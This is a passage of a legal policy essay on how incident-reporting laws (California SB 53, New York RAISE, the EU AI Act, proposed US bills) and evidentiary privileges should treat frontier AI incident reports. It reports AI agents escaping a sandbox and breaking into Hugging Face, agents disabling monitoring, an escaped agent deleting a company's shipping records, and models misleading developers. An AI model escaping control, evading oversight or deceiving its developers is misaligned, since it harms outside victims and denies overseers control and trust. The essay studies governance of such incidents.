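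A truthful report can expose the developer to a fine. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. As METR explains in a guide to the law, these commitments are legally binding, and a developer that breaks them can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises that staff will stop a test after a security alert, an incident report that describes two ignored alerts is good evidence of a violation.

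SB 53's rule against lying is narrower. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, or about how the developer manages that risk, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false date of discovery in a report on a smaller incident might not concern catastrophic risk. Where the rule applies, proof is straightforward because the state can show the court the report and compare it with the logs.

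### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53

According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI did not have to report the attack to California because SB 53 covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The first reason is mostly right and probably sufficient. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model both count if they result in death or bodily injury. A third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were clearly out of OpenAI's control, but nobody has reported that they injured anyone, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

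KQED's summary omits the fourth kind of incident, which requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to this category, and only to a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and KQED observes that the models "were not told to leave the building". California could therefore have argued that the exclusion did not apply, though it would still have had to show deception and materially increased catastrophic risk. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring, which comes closer to the definition.

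The narrow definition was a political choice. KQED reports that State Senator Scott Wiener had to soften his bill to overcome industry opposition, though he still considers the law strong. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the most ambitious AI bills have stalled and more modest ones that mirror industry practice have passed.

Because of this definition, SB 53 also protects voluntary reports, such as reports of near misses, less clearly than required ones. Subdivision (f) exempts "a report of a critical safety incident" from public-records requests. If the Hugging Face attack was not a critical safety incident, that exemption would not have covered a voluntary report from OpenAI, and the company would have had to rely on more general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

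### New York and Illinois

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as oversight built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed to amend it to follow California's approach more closely. Its incident-reporting rules differ from California's mainly in how quickly developers must report. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, adds annual independent audits from 2028.

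Neither law reliably keeps a developer's report out of court. American courts interpret statutory privileges narrowly and rarely infer a privilege from a promise of confidentiality. New York's civil procedure rules entitle parties to "full disclosure" of everything material and necessary to a case, and an exemption from the state's Freedom of Information Law does not override that right. The shorter deadline of 72 hours may also make reports easier to attack later, because engineers often have only a theory about the cause that soon after an incident. If the theory proves wrong, a plaintiff could present it as an admission or a lie.

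### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

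The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that OpenAI has signed, turns "undue delay" into fixed deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The five-day category includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company. Under that wording, the Hugging Face attack looks reportable in the EU, even though it wasn't in California. OpenAI might argue that one of the models was unreleased and so not yet on the European market.

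Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they receive confidential and to protect trade secrets, but it places no such duty on the company. The Act does not make incident reports inadmissible or excuse a developer from producing its own copy, so national procedural law governs both questions. Courts in much of continental Europe order far less disclosure than American courts, which gives developers some practical protection. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, will reduce that protection. It treats AI software as a product and requires courts to order disclosure of relevant evidence once an injured person has made a plausible case.

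The EU has written a stronger rule elsewhere. Its 2014 directive on damages for competition violations prohibits courts from ordering disclosure of the confession a cartel member makes to a competition authority in return for leniency. The AI Act has no equivalent for incident reports.

Filing a report in Europe could also undo its protection elsewhere. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) reviewed SB 53, the AI Act and the Code of Practice, and proposed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination. If governments coordinate, developers will send similar accounts to several of them. A privilege in one country does not automatically cover a copy filed in another, so an American plaintiff could ask the developer for what it told European regulators.

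### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced his bill on June 25, 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). He described it as an early-warning mechanism for policymakers, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS. Developers would have seven days to give the Secretary of Commerce a detailed description of any "reportable activity". The Secretary would decide by regulation which models and developers the law covers.

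Reportable activity covers much more than SB 53's critical safety incidents. It includes a model's attempts to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also includes certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help people build biological weapons, and serious incidents that were avoided only by luck. Behavior in a test is exempt only if the developer designed the test to elicit it, the model is not in production, and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. The Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable, because OpenAI had not designed its test to make agents attack outsiders.

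In return for these broad duties, section 2(d) exempts submissions from the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and from state and local disclosure laws. Under the section, submitting information also does not waive attorney-client privilege, work-product protection or trade-secret protection. OpenAI could therefore have given the Commerce Department an analysis that CrowdStrike wrote for OpenAI's lawyers without giving Hugging Face grounds to argue that OpenAI had waived privilege.

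Under section 2(d)(4)(A), a report may not be "received in evidence, subjected to discovery, or otherwise used" in a civil or criminal action or an administrative proceeding against the developer that submitted it. "Otherwise used" could stop a plaintiff from quoting a leaked report in a complaint or confronting a witness with it. Much of the section's wording resembles that of the federal statute on cyber-incident reporting. Unlike Rule 408, the section has no exception that lets prosecutors use admissions made to a regulator. As federal law, it would also bind state courts, as a similar bar on highway-safety records did in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003).

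The bar applies only in proceedings against the developer that filed the report. If Hugging Face sued the maker of Artifactory over the software's flaw, OpenAI's report could be evidence. A plaintiff who sued an OpenAI executive personally could also ask for it. An Attorney General's investigative subpoena, issued before any lawsuit, may not count as discovery in an "action" or "proceeding", so a state might be able to obtain a report that it could not later use.

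**The "sole purpose" test.** The same protection covers any communication or material "created for the sole purpose of preparing or submitting such a report". A draft report and an email to the company's lawyers about its wording would qualify. An engineer's timeline would not if the team also needed it to fix the fault or brief the board. Most useful documents created after a serious incident have more than one purpose, so the test leaves much of the engineering record open to plaintiffs. It also gives companies a reason to create two sets of documents, one with little detail for repairing the system and a franker one labeled as preparation for the report. A judge would then have to decide whether the second set was in fact created only to prepare the report.

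**The bar on government enforcement.** Section 2(d)(4)(B) prevents any federal, state or local government from using submitted information "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against" the developer. Because it protects "information submitted" rather than the report, it comes closer to protecting facts. If a developer attaches its server logs to a report, a private plaintiff can still demand them from the developer, since they already existed. But a state might have to show that it had obtained the logs another way before using them in an enforcement action. Developers would therefore have an incentive to attach as much as possible.

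The words "to regulate" could hinder even the agency that receives the reports. If several developers reported that agents had escaped through package servers, the Commerce Department might want to require all of them to isolate those servers. Each developer could object that the government was using that developer's information to regulate it.

**The carve-outs.** Section 2(d)(4)(C) has three exceptions to these bars:

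- The Secretary or any other agency may use the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. This would probably allow the package-server rule, but the bill defines "agency" by reference to a statute that covers only federal bodies, so a state attorney general could not rely on it.
- The government may use a report to determine compliance with the reporting law and to enforce it.
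- Liability for the incident itself survives if someone can establish it from information "obtained independently of the report". Hugging Face could still sue on the basis of its own server records. The bill does not specify who must prove that information is independent.

The bill would reverse the settlement rules' results for the escaped agent that deleted a logistics company's shipping records. The early notice, which no settlement rule protected, would become a privileged report if the Secretary's regulations covered the developer. The root-cause letter from the fifth week would also be privileged, because the bill requires supplemental reports as new material information becomes available. The penalty letter from the eighth month is not a report, so it would still have only the limited protection of Rule 408. Under the bill, a cautious lawyer would advise the developer to put its full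 explanation in the reports and avoid making new admissions during negotiations.

The bill would change little in California's current case. OpenAI gave its count of 80 incidents to the state Attorney General, not to the Secretary of Commerce, so the count would not be privileged.

### The missing exception for false reports

Moran's bill has no express exception for fraud, but its carve-out for enforcing the reporting law covers some of the same conduct. Suppose a developer reports three escapes when its logs show forty. The Secretary could subpoena the logs, take testimony under oath, order the developer to produce omitted records, and use the report to prove a violation. The maximum penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a false report left uncorrected for 100 days could bring up to $200 million in penalties.

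Even this is uncertain, because the bill does not prohibit false statements. The Secretary would have to argue that a false account is not the "detailed description" that the law requires, or that it omits required information the developer knew. The developer could answer that it had to supply that information only "to the extent known at the time of submission". That phrase rightly protects engineers who misunderstood an incident in its first week, but it is also the most natural defense for a dishonest company.

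The carve-out probably does not reach a criminal prosecution for lying. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency. To convict a developer, prosecutors would normally need to show the jury its report, and the bill bars the report from any criminal action against the developer that submitted it. The carve-out covers only "the requirements of this section", and section 1001 is not one of them. A court might resist this reading, since Congress probably did not want to legalize lying to the Commerce Department. As written, though, the bill would make it easier to prosecute the employee who wrote the report than the company that told the employee what to write.

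The carve-out also doesn't help a plaintiff who needs a truthful report as evidence. Suppose a developer accurately tells the Secretary that it has lost control of its agents 80 times, and in the same week tells customers that its tests have never escaped human control. The developer has complied with the reporting law, so there is nothing to enforce. The report is the best proof that the developer knew its public statement was false, but neither a defrauded customer nor a state could use it. They would have to prove that knowledge from logs, emails and testimony.

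A supporter of the bill could argue that one well-equipped enforcer is enough, because the Secretary would have broader investigative powers than most plaintiffs and developers might report more if only one agency could punish them for mistakes. That argument has some force if the Commerce Department reads reports skeptically and is willing to fine the companies that send them. But if the department comes to value their cooperation too much to challenge them, no one outside the federal government can step in. Congress would have some oversight, because the Secretary must notify ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days about supplemental reports. The bill does not require notice of other initial reports, and members of Congress could not bring a penalty case.

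### The FRONTIER Act and the November proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack. In the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin called the escape exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

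The bill's definition of a critical safety incident follows California's but drops the injury requirement, so any "loss of control" of a frontier model counts. A developer must report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also report it to law enforcement within 24 hours. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have qualified, and many of the 80 incidents OpenAI mentioned to California might have too.

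The July text makes these reports confidential but not inadmissible. The Under Secretary must limit access to staff who need to know and protect the reports from unauthorized access. The section on incident reports does not bar their discovery or their use as evidence, and it has no rule against waiver. It also has no FOIA exemption, although the section on independent assessments does. The government could still withhold many of the reports under FOIA's general exemption for confidential commercial information.

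The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports, and those who do can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Moran's bill, by contrast, tries to separate reporting from enforcement. The FRONTIER Act also has no provision overriding state disclosure laws, so a copy held by a state official might be open to a public-records request in that state even if the federal copy is not.

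The bill would displace some state laws but would not protect developers from the rest. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of a clause that stops states from imposing their own incident-reporting rules. The clause preserves generally applicable laws, including those behind California's claims against OpenAI, which rest on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta could therefore opt in, receive a federal incident report and use it in a similar suit.

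Dishonesty would be easier to prove under the FRONTIER Act than under Moran's bill, because incident reports stay admissible. Prosecutors could use a report in a section 1001 case, and a customer could use it to show that the company's public statements were false. The Act's specific ban on knowingly false statements doesn't cover incident reports, only the transparency reports that developers publish when they release a model. The Act is weaker on detection, because its incident-reporting section gives the Under Secretary no power to subpoena logs.

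By early September, the bill had gone no further than referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted the committee to take it up that month and add rules on keeping models contained, Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

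The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a separate proposal, the SAFE AI Act, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A summary or an outline cannot show whether a report would be privileged, because that depends on exact wording, such as whether a clause covers discovery as well as evidence. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, lapses and must be introduced again.

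## Choosing which material the privilege covers

Anyone who revives these bills in the next Congress must first decide what the privilege covers. In the earlier example, by the fifth week after its agent deleted the shipping records, the developer has a report for the regulator, several drafts, notes from an internal investigation, and the logs, alerts and staff messages that the investigators read. A statute could protect only the report, or also the drafts, the investigation and even the facts in the logs. Each extension makes it safer for the developer to write frankly but leaves the logistics company with less evidence.

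### Why the privilege should stop short of the facts

A privilege for the report has to cover its drafts and the discussion of their wording as well, because protecting only the report achieves little. Suppose an engineer's first draft says that the on-call team closed both alerts without investigating them, and the version that reaches the regulator says that "alert handling fell short of expectations". If the logistics company can demand the draft, the privilege covers only the milder sentence, and the developer's lawyers will tell engineers to stop writing drafts.

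Whether to cover the internal investigation is a harder choice, because the investigation is how the developer finds out what went wrong. Investigators interview the engineer who switched off the network filter, work out why nobody restored it, and rerun the agent to see whether it escapes again. If the privilege doesn't cover this work, a plaintiff can ask for the investigators' notes instead of the report. But covering it denies the plaintiff what may be the best account of the cause that anyone will write.

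Protecting the facts would go too far. Moran's bar on government enforcement already gives developers a reason to attach records to their reports, and a privilege that covered facts would extend that incentive to private lawsuits. The developer could attach the agent's full logs, the filter's settings and the on-call team's messages, and the logistics company could not then use any of them to prove how its records disappeared. Even a company with nothing to hide might attach everything on its lawyers' advice, and the regulator would have to search through terabytes for the few records that mattered.

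Regulators need the records, so banning attachments would not solve this problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that incident reports include redacted activity logs, the exact model version and details of the tools an agent used. A better rule is that attaching a record to a report does not change the record's legal status. The regulator may have to keep its copy confidential, but a plaintiff can still demand the original from the developer. Congress wrote a similar rule for hospitals in 2005, and courts have been defining its limits since.

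### The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act followed an Institute of Medicine report estimating that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year, mostly because of faulty systems rather than reckless individuals. Justice Scott (2014) explains in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* that hospitals had little incentive to share accounts of those errors because they feared plaintiffs would obtain them.

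Under the Act, a hospital can send accounts of errors and near misses to a patient safety organization, a body that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has certified to analyze them. These organizations look for patterns and recommend safer practices. They do not regulate hospitals, and hospitals work with them voluntarily. The Act calls a hospital's process for collecting and analyzing this information its "patient safety evaluation system". In practice, this system is often a database.

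The privilege covers "patient safety work product". The definition, which appears with the privilege in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 299b–22*, takes in data, reports, records, memoranda, analyses and statements of three kinds:

- material that a hospital assembles or develops for reporting to a patient safety organization, and does report
- material that a patient safety organization develops for its own safety work
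- material that reveals the deliberations or analysis of the hospital's evaluation system, or the fact that the hospital reported something through it

The definition of work product gives root-cause analyses as an example. Courts and agencies can't subpoena work product, litigants can't obtain it in discovery, and the statute restricts its use as evidence. It is also exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

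The definition excludes medical records, billing information and "any other original patient or provider record". It also excludes information that the hospital collects, maintains or develops separately from its evaluation system. A copy of such information sent to a patient safety organization "shall not by reason of its reporting be considered ...", so a hospital can't protect a medication chart by attaching it to a report.

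The Act has an exception for criminal cases, but a judge must first read the material privately and find that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available from any other source. If an AI statute copied this exception, prosecutors investigating the attack on the logistics company could not obtain the developer's analysis when they could prove the same facts from its logs and its engineers' testimony. Under the U.S. Code, disclosure in a criminal case ends the material's confidentiality but not its privilege, so the logistics company might be able to read the analysis in the court file but still be unable to use it in its own lawsuit.

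### When another law requires the same record

States also require hospitals to record accidents, and much of the litigation has concerned records that serve both state law and the federal safety system. In *Tibbs*, Luvetta Goff died after elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital, and a surgical nurse wrote a report the same day. The hospital created all its incident reports in the database it shared with its patient safety organization. When Goff's estate asked for the nurse's report, Goff's surgeons argued that it was privileged because it existed only in that database.

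The Kentucky Supreme Court rejected that argument. Kentucky regulations require hospitals to keep incident investigation reports, and Scott concluded that a hospital could not make the required information privileged under federal law by storing it only in its safety system. He relied on a House committee report that listed "logs of operations" and "primary information at the time of events" among the records the Act leaves unprotected. The dissenting judges worried that hospitals would stop participating if judges could search their safety databases for unprotected material.

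Only three judges joined that reasoning, so it did not bind later courts. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse*, Justice Keller (2016) won a majority for a compromise. If a hospital shows that it has met its state reporting duties, the judge has no reason to look inside its safety system. If it hasn't, the judge can read the files privately and release to the plaintiff only the information that state-mandated reports usually contain.

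By then, HHS had warned that hospitals seemed to be misusing the privilege in two ways. Some kept a legally required record only in the safety system and then refused to disclose it. Others made the required record elsewhere, put a duplicate in the safety system, destroyed the original, and claimed that the duplicate was privileged. HHS treated the surviving duplicate as an original record, and Keller adopted that approach.

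The Florida Supreme Court reached a similar result under different state law in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). Marie Charles had suffered a severe neurological injury, and her family wanted the hospital's reports of adverse incidents. Florida law requires hospitals to create such reports, and a 2004 amendment to the state constitution gives patients access to them. The court held that the reports were not work product, regardless of where the hospital had stored them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the hospital's appeal, according to WUSF (2017).

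A Florida appeals court read *Charles* narrowly, though the decision could have ended the privilege for any report with a second purpose. In *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles*, Judge Nordby (2022) upheld the privilege for a report that an employee wrote twelve days after a difficult birth. State law did not require the report, and the hospital had sent it to its patient safety organization. The appeals court asked the Florida Supreme Court to decide the point, but the parties settled before it answered. The American Association for Justice's *Wiles v. Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc* (2023) presents the other side, describing the report as one that the hospital kept under state recordkeeping requirements.

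A federal appeals court has since rejected the idea that work product must have a single purpose. Dr. Tara Loux, whom BayCare had fired after surgical errors, wanted its files on other doctors who had made errors and kept their jobs. A trial judge ordered BayCare to produce the files because it also used them for internal purposes such as risk management. Judge Brasher (2024), in *In re BayCare Medical Group*, found no "sole purpose" requirement in the Act, so BayCare could use them for any purpose within the company, provided it met its duties under state law with separate records. The trial judge then read the files privately and found them privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

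Courts have therefore mostly resolved the conflict by asking whether another law required the record, rather than how many purposes it served. The Kentucky Supreme Court took that approach in December 2025 in *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen*. Marietta Jones had broken her hip in a fall at a hospital. She could not remember the fall, and her medical record did not show where or how it happened. The hospital had an eight-page incident report from that day and a 40-page root-cause analysis. Justice Bisig (2025) held that Jones could have the incident report, because state regulations require hospitals to track incidents, but that she could not have any part of the analysis, including its factual passages.

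This is harsher than the trial judge's solution, which was to give Jones the facts and redact the rest. But Bisig noted that Jones could still seek the same facts through depositions, written questions and requests for other documents. The ruling also avoids a dispute over every sentence, since a root-cause analysis contains hundreds that fall between a fact, such as "the filter was off for nine days", and a statement that is partly a judgment, such as "the filter was off because nobody owned it".

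### What an AI statute would have to change

An AI statute can't copy the hospital rule without changes, because an AI incident report to a regulator is usually a legal duty. Bisig quotes HHS guidance that information prepared to meet a health oversight agency's requirements is not work product. Applied to AI, the same principle would not protect the 72-hour notice or any later report the law required. Moran's bill in the U.S. House would protect those required reports.

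The *Kitchen* documents suggest a compromise. The law could require a factual notice that carries no privilege, and protect the explanation of cause that follows. Plaintiffs would be sure to get a basic record, and the privilege would cover an engineer's frank opinion about why something failed, which is the part a regulator can least easily compel. The statute would have to list what the notice must contain, including when each alert arrived, who handled it, which systems the agent reached and which safeguards were off. Otherwise developers could file an empty notice. Developers would object that the list gives plaintiffs most of what they need. It does, but plaintiffs could get the same facts in discovery, later and at greater cost.

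The hospital cases also depend on records that other laws require. The Federal Register (2008), which contains HHS's main rule under the Act, explains that a hospital must meet its other legal duties with unprotected information, even if that means repeating work already done inside the safety system. AI developers have fewer such duties. If the statute protected everything that no other law required, as in *Wiles*, it might protect nearly the whole investigation and leave plaintiffs with very little.

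A developer may also delete its original records on schedule. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept user inputs and model outputs for 30 days by default, with longer periods for some policy violations. Under such a policy, a developer could attach an agent's log to a report on the sixth day, delete the original on the thirtieth, and claim privilege over the only copy. The statute should require developers to keep the originals once they discover an incident, and should treat the only surviving copy as the original.

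### Analyses with more than one purpose

Even with these rules, a judge will have to classify an analysis that engineers, lawyers and a regulator all use. Courts have developed three tests for documents with several purposes, mainly in disputes over whether a company wrote something to prepare for litigation or obtain legal advice. A drafter could apply any of them to a reporting privilege by making reporting to the regulator the protected purpose.

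The sole-purpose test is the strictest. The High Court of Australia adopted it in *Grant v Downs* (1976), a case about reports on the death of a psychiatric patient. A document prepared with any other purpose of substance is not privileged. Moran's bill uses the same words for drafts and supporting material. An analysis written for engineers, lawyers and a regulator would be unprotected.

The dominant-purpose test protects a document only if the protected purpose outweighed the others. The House of Lords adopted it in *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), after two locomotives collided and killed a railway employee. The Board had written an internal report both to prevent further accidents and to inform its lawyers. The two purposes were equally important, so neither was dominant, and the employee's widow got the report. Australia later replaced its sole-purpose test with this one.

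Two Australian data breaches show how hard the test is to satisfy. After hackers stole the personal information of millions of Optus customers in 2022, the telecommunications company commissioned a review from Deloitte. Optus told a court that the review was for legal advice and litigation. But it had announced the review in a press release that did not mention lawyers and described the aim as understanding what happened and preventing it from happening again. In *Singtel Optus v Robertson* (2024), the Full Federal Court upheld a ruling that the legal purpose was not dominant.

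The health insurer Medibank lost a similar claim over three Deloitte reports in *McClure v Medibank* (2025), partly because the reports also served to satisfy Australia's prudential regulator. The judge accepted the claim for some work by other security consultants that was more closely tied to legal advice. Under a reporting privilege, the regulator's involvement would be a reason to grant protection rather than deny it. Other purposes, such as repairing systems and reassuring customers, would continue to count against protection, and an analysis that served engineers, lawyers and a regulator equally would still be unprotected.

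Under the because-of test, used in many US federal courts, the judge asks whether the company would have produced a similar document without the prospect of litigation. In *United States v. Adlman* (1998), the Second Circuit held that a memo about likely tax litigation over a merger could be protected even though the company wanted it for a business decision, but not if the company would have written essentially the same memo anyway.

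Capital One failed this test after its 2019 breach, which affected about 100 million people in the United States. The bank already had an incident response contract with the security firm Mandiant. After the breach, its outside lawyers signed a new agreement for Mandiant to do much the same work and report to them. Capital One initially paid from a budget it had labeled "business critical" and shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give customers the report, because it had not shown that Mandiant would have written anything different without the threat of lawsuits.

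When engineers would have needed an analysis anyway, the because-of test gives the same result as the other two. The tests give different results when the reporting law changes what the developer writes. Suppose an engineer repairs the network filter in an hour and leaves a two-line note. The developer would have stopped there, but the law requires a full explanation, so the developer writes 25 pages that its engineers also find useful.

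| Test | What the judge asks | Analysis needed for repairs anyway | 25 pages written because of the law, also useful to engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole purpose | Did the document have any other purpose? | Unprotected | Unprotected if the developer always meant engineers to use it |
| Dominant purpose | Did reporting outweigh the other purposes? | Unprotected unless reporting clearly mattered more | Probably protected |
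| Because of | Would a similar document exist without the reporting law? | Unprotected | Protected |
| Patient-safety approach after *BayCare* | Did the reporting process produce it, and did no other law require it? | Protected | Protected |

The sole-purpose test is the worst for safety because it rewards the developer for keeping its frankest analysis from its own engineers, and Moran's bill would do the same. The dominant-purpose and because-of tests reduce that problem but leave the developer unsure whether the privilege will apply. The developer has to write the analysis within weeks, and a judge may rule on its purpose years later after studying press releases and budget codes.

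The patient-safety approach is easier to predict and lets engineers read everything, but a developer could route every investigation through the reporting process. It therefore suits AI only if the statute also requires the unprivileged factual notice and keeps the original records available. With those two conditions, it is probably the best of the four. A legislature unwilling to impose them should prefer the because-of test, which at least lets plaintiffs obtain the analyses that a developer would have produced anyway.

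### Sorting AI records

Under a rule that protects analysis and leaves operating records alone, the main records of an AI incident would divide as follows.

| Record | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) | No | They existed before the report, and investigators may need the exact version to reproduce the incident |
| Agent transcripts, including prompts, reasoning traces and actions | No | They are the primary record of what the agent did |
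| Monitoring alerts and the record of who closed them | No | They show what the developer knew and when |
| Evaluation results from before the incident | No | The developer ran the tests to build or release the model |
| Tests run afterward to explain the incident to the regulator | Yes | They are part of the analysis, and others can repeat them |
| Staff messages sent while handling the incident | No | They are part of the response and would exist without a report |
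| Investigators' messages about causes or the report's wording | Yes | They are deliberations about the report |
| Written explanation of cause | Yes, once submitted | It is the candid judgment that the privilege exists to encourage |

A judge can restrict access to model weights even if the privilege does not cover them. The weights may be the developer's most valuable trade secret and dangerous in the wrong hands. The judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see them and where, or have a neutral expert run the model on the developer's premises. Transcripts may also contain users' private information, which the developer can redact. A privilege is the wrong tool for these problems because it would keep the evidence out altogether.

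Staff messages will cause the most disputes. An engineer might write in chat on the night of the incident, "The agent is out, and I think it's because I turned off the filter." The message contains an opinion about cause, but she wrote it while trying to stop the agent, so it is unprotected. If she repeats it to an investigator two weeks later, the investigator's note is protected, but the logistics company can still ask her under oath whether she turned off the filter. Brasher made the same point about hospitals, where the fact that an adverse incident occurred is not privileged even though the files may be.

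An analysis that an AI model writes from the logs is harder to classify. After an incident as large as the Hugging Face attack, a developer would probably ask a model to read the transcripts first. Software would produce the analysis automatically, as it does a log, but the analysis would also explain what went wrong, as an investigator's memo does.

The time at which the developer ran the model is a useful starting point. If a monitoring model summarizes every agent's activity each hour, its summary of the night of the escape is an operating record, like an alert, and should not be protected. If investigators ask a model two weeks later to explain the escape for the regulator, its answer serves the same purpose as an engineer's memo.

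Privilege may make a model's analysis more candid even though the model has no career or reputation to protect, because the developer decides whether to run the analysis and what to ask. If plaintiffs could obtain every answer, the developer's lawyers might forbid the question, or have the model list possible contributing factors without ranking them. The case for protecting a model's analysis is still weaker than for an engineer's memo, because a plaintiff who has the logs can run a model of its own. It is strongest where the logs make little sense without the developer's knowledge of its own systems.

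The statute should treat a model's sorting of the records differently from its explanation of them. A table that lists each time an agent reached the internet, with the matching log entry, contains only pre-existing facts. If that table is privileged, a plaintiff with few resources may have to search millions of entries to rebuild it. In *Kitchen*, the court protected the whole analysis, including the facts in it, and a court could do the same if a developer puts the table and the explanation in one document. A drafter can avoid that result by requiring developers to produce the table as a separate, unprotected document.

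Because AI analyses are easy to produce, a developer could also run twenty with slightly different instructions and submit the mildest. A developer that wants the privilege should have to keep all of them, along with the instructions and the exact model version, so that a judge can check what the developer left out.

Sometimes the model that writes the analysis is also the one that escaped. If investigators ask it why it attacked the logistics company, its answer is evidence about the model as well as an explanation of the incident. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasoning does not always match the process that produced its behavior. If the answer contradicts the transcripts, that may show that the model misleads its developers, which could itself be a reportable incident. The exchange should be unprotected, like any other transcript of the model under investigation. Any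 written assessment of the exchange that the investigators prepare for the regulator would be privileged.

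## Choosing which uses to bar, and for whom

A statute that privileges a developer's explanation of an incident must also specify who may not use it, and for what purposes. A newspaper might want to publish the root-cause letter about the disabled network filter and the closed alerts, and the logistics company whose records the agent deleted might want to show it to a jury. The regulator might want to base a penalty on it, and a prosecutor might want to use it to decide which employees to question. A legislature can forbid any one of these uses and allow the rest.

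### Secrecy and denials of fault

The weakest bar exempts reports from public-records requests, as SB 53 already does. This barely affects regulators, who can still read the reports and act on them. But it can seriously disadvantage injured parties, since a company that doesn't know an AI agent entered its servers can't sue or ask for the logs.

Copying confidentiality rules written for cybersecurity would make this problem worse. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) covers reports to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its protections, in the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, require CISA to anonymize "the victim who reported the information" before it shares lessons with others. A hospital that reports a ransomware attack is usually the victim, but a developer that reports an escaped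 agent may have caused the harm, and the victims are other people. An AI statute should therefore require the developer to notify anyone whose systems or data its agent reached, even if the rest of the report stays secret.

A slightly stronger bar provides that filing a report is not an admission of fault. The US Food and Drug Administration has such a rule for medical devices (21 CFR 803.16). A manufacturer's report is not necessarily an admission that its device caused an injury, and the manufacturer may deny that it did. Such a bar does little harm to injured people or regulators, who can still obtain the report and argue from its contents. It protects a developer whose first theory of an incident turns out to be wrong. It would give little protection to the root-cause letter, which is damaging because of what it reveals about the filter and the alerts.

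### Keeping reports out of court

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air crashes and other major transport accidents. Under section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, no part of its accident reports "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages". Airlines and manufacturers benefit from this rule even though they don't write the reports. After a United Airlines jet crashed at Sioux City in 1989, plaintiffs planned to use the board's report to support their claims, including those for punitive damages. United and General Electric, the engine maker, asked the judge to exclude any reference to the report (*In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa*, Northern District of Illinois, 1991).

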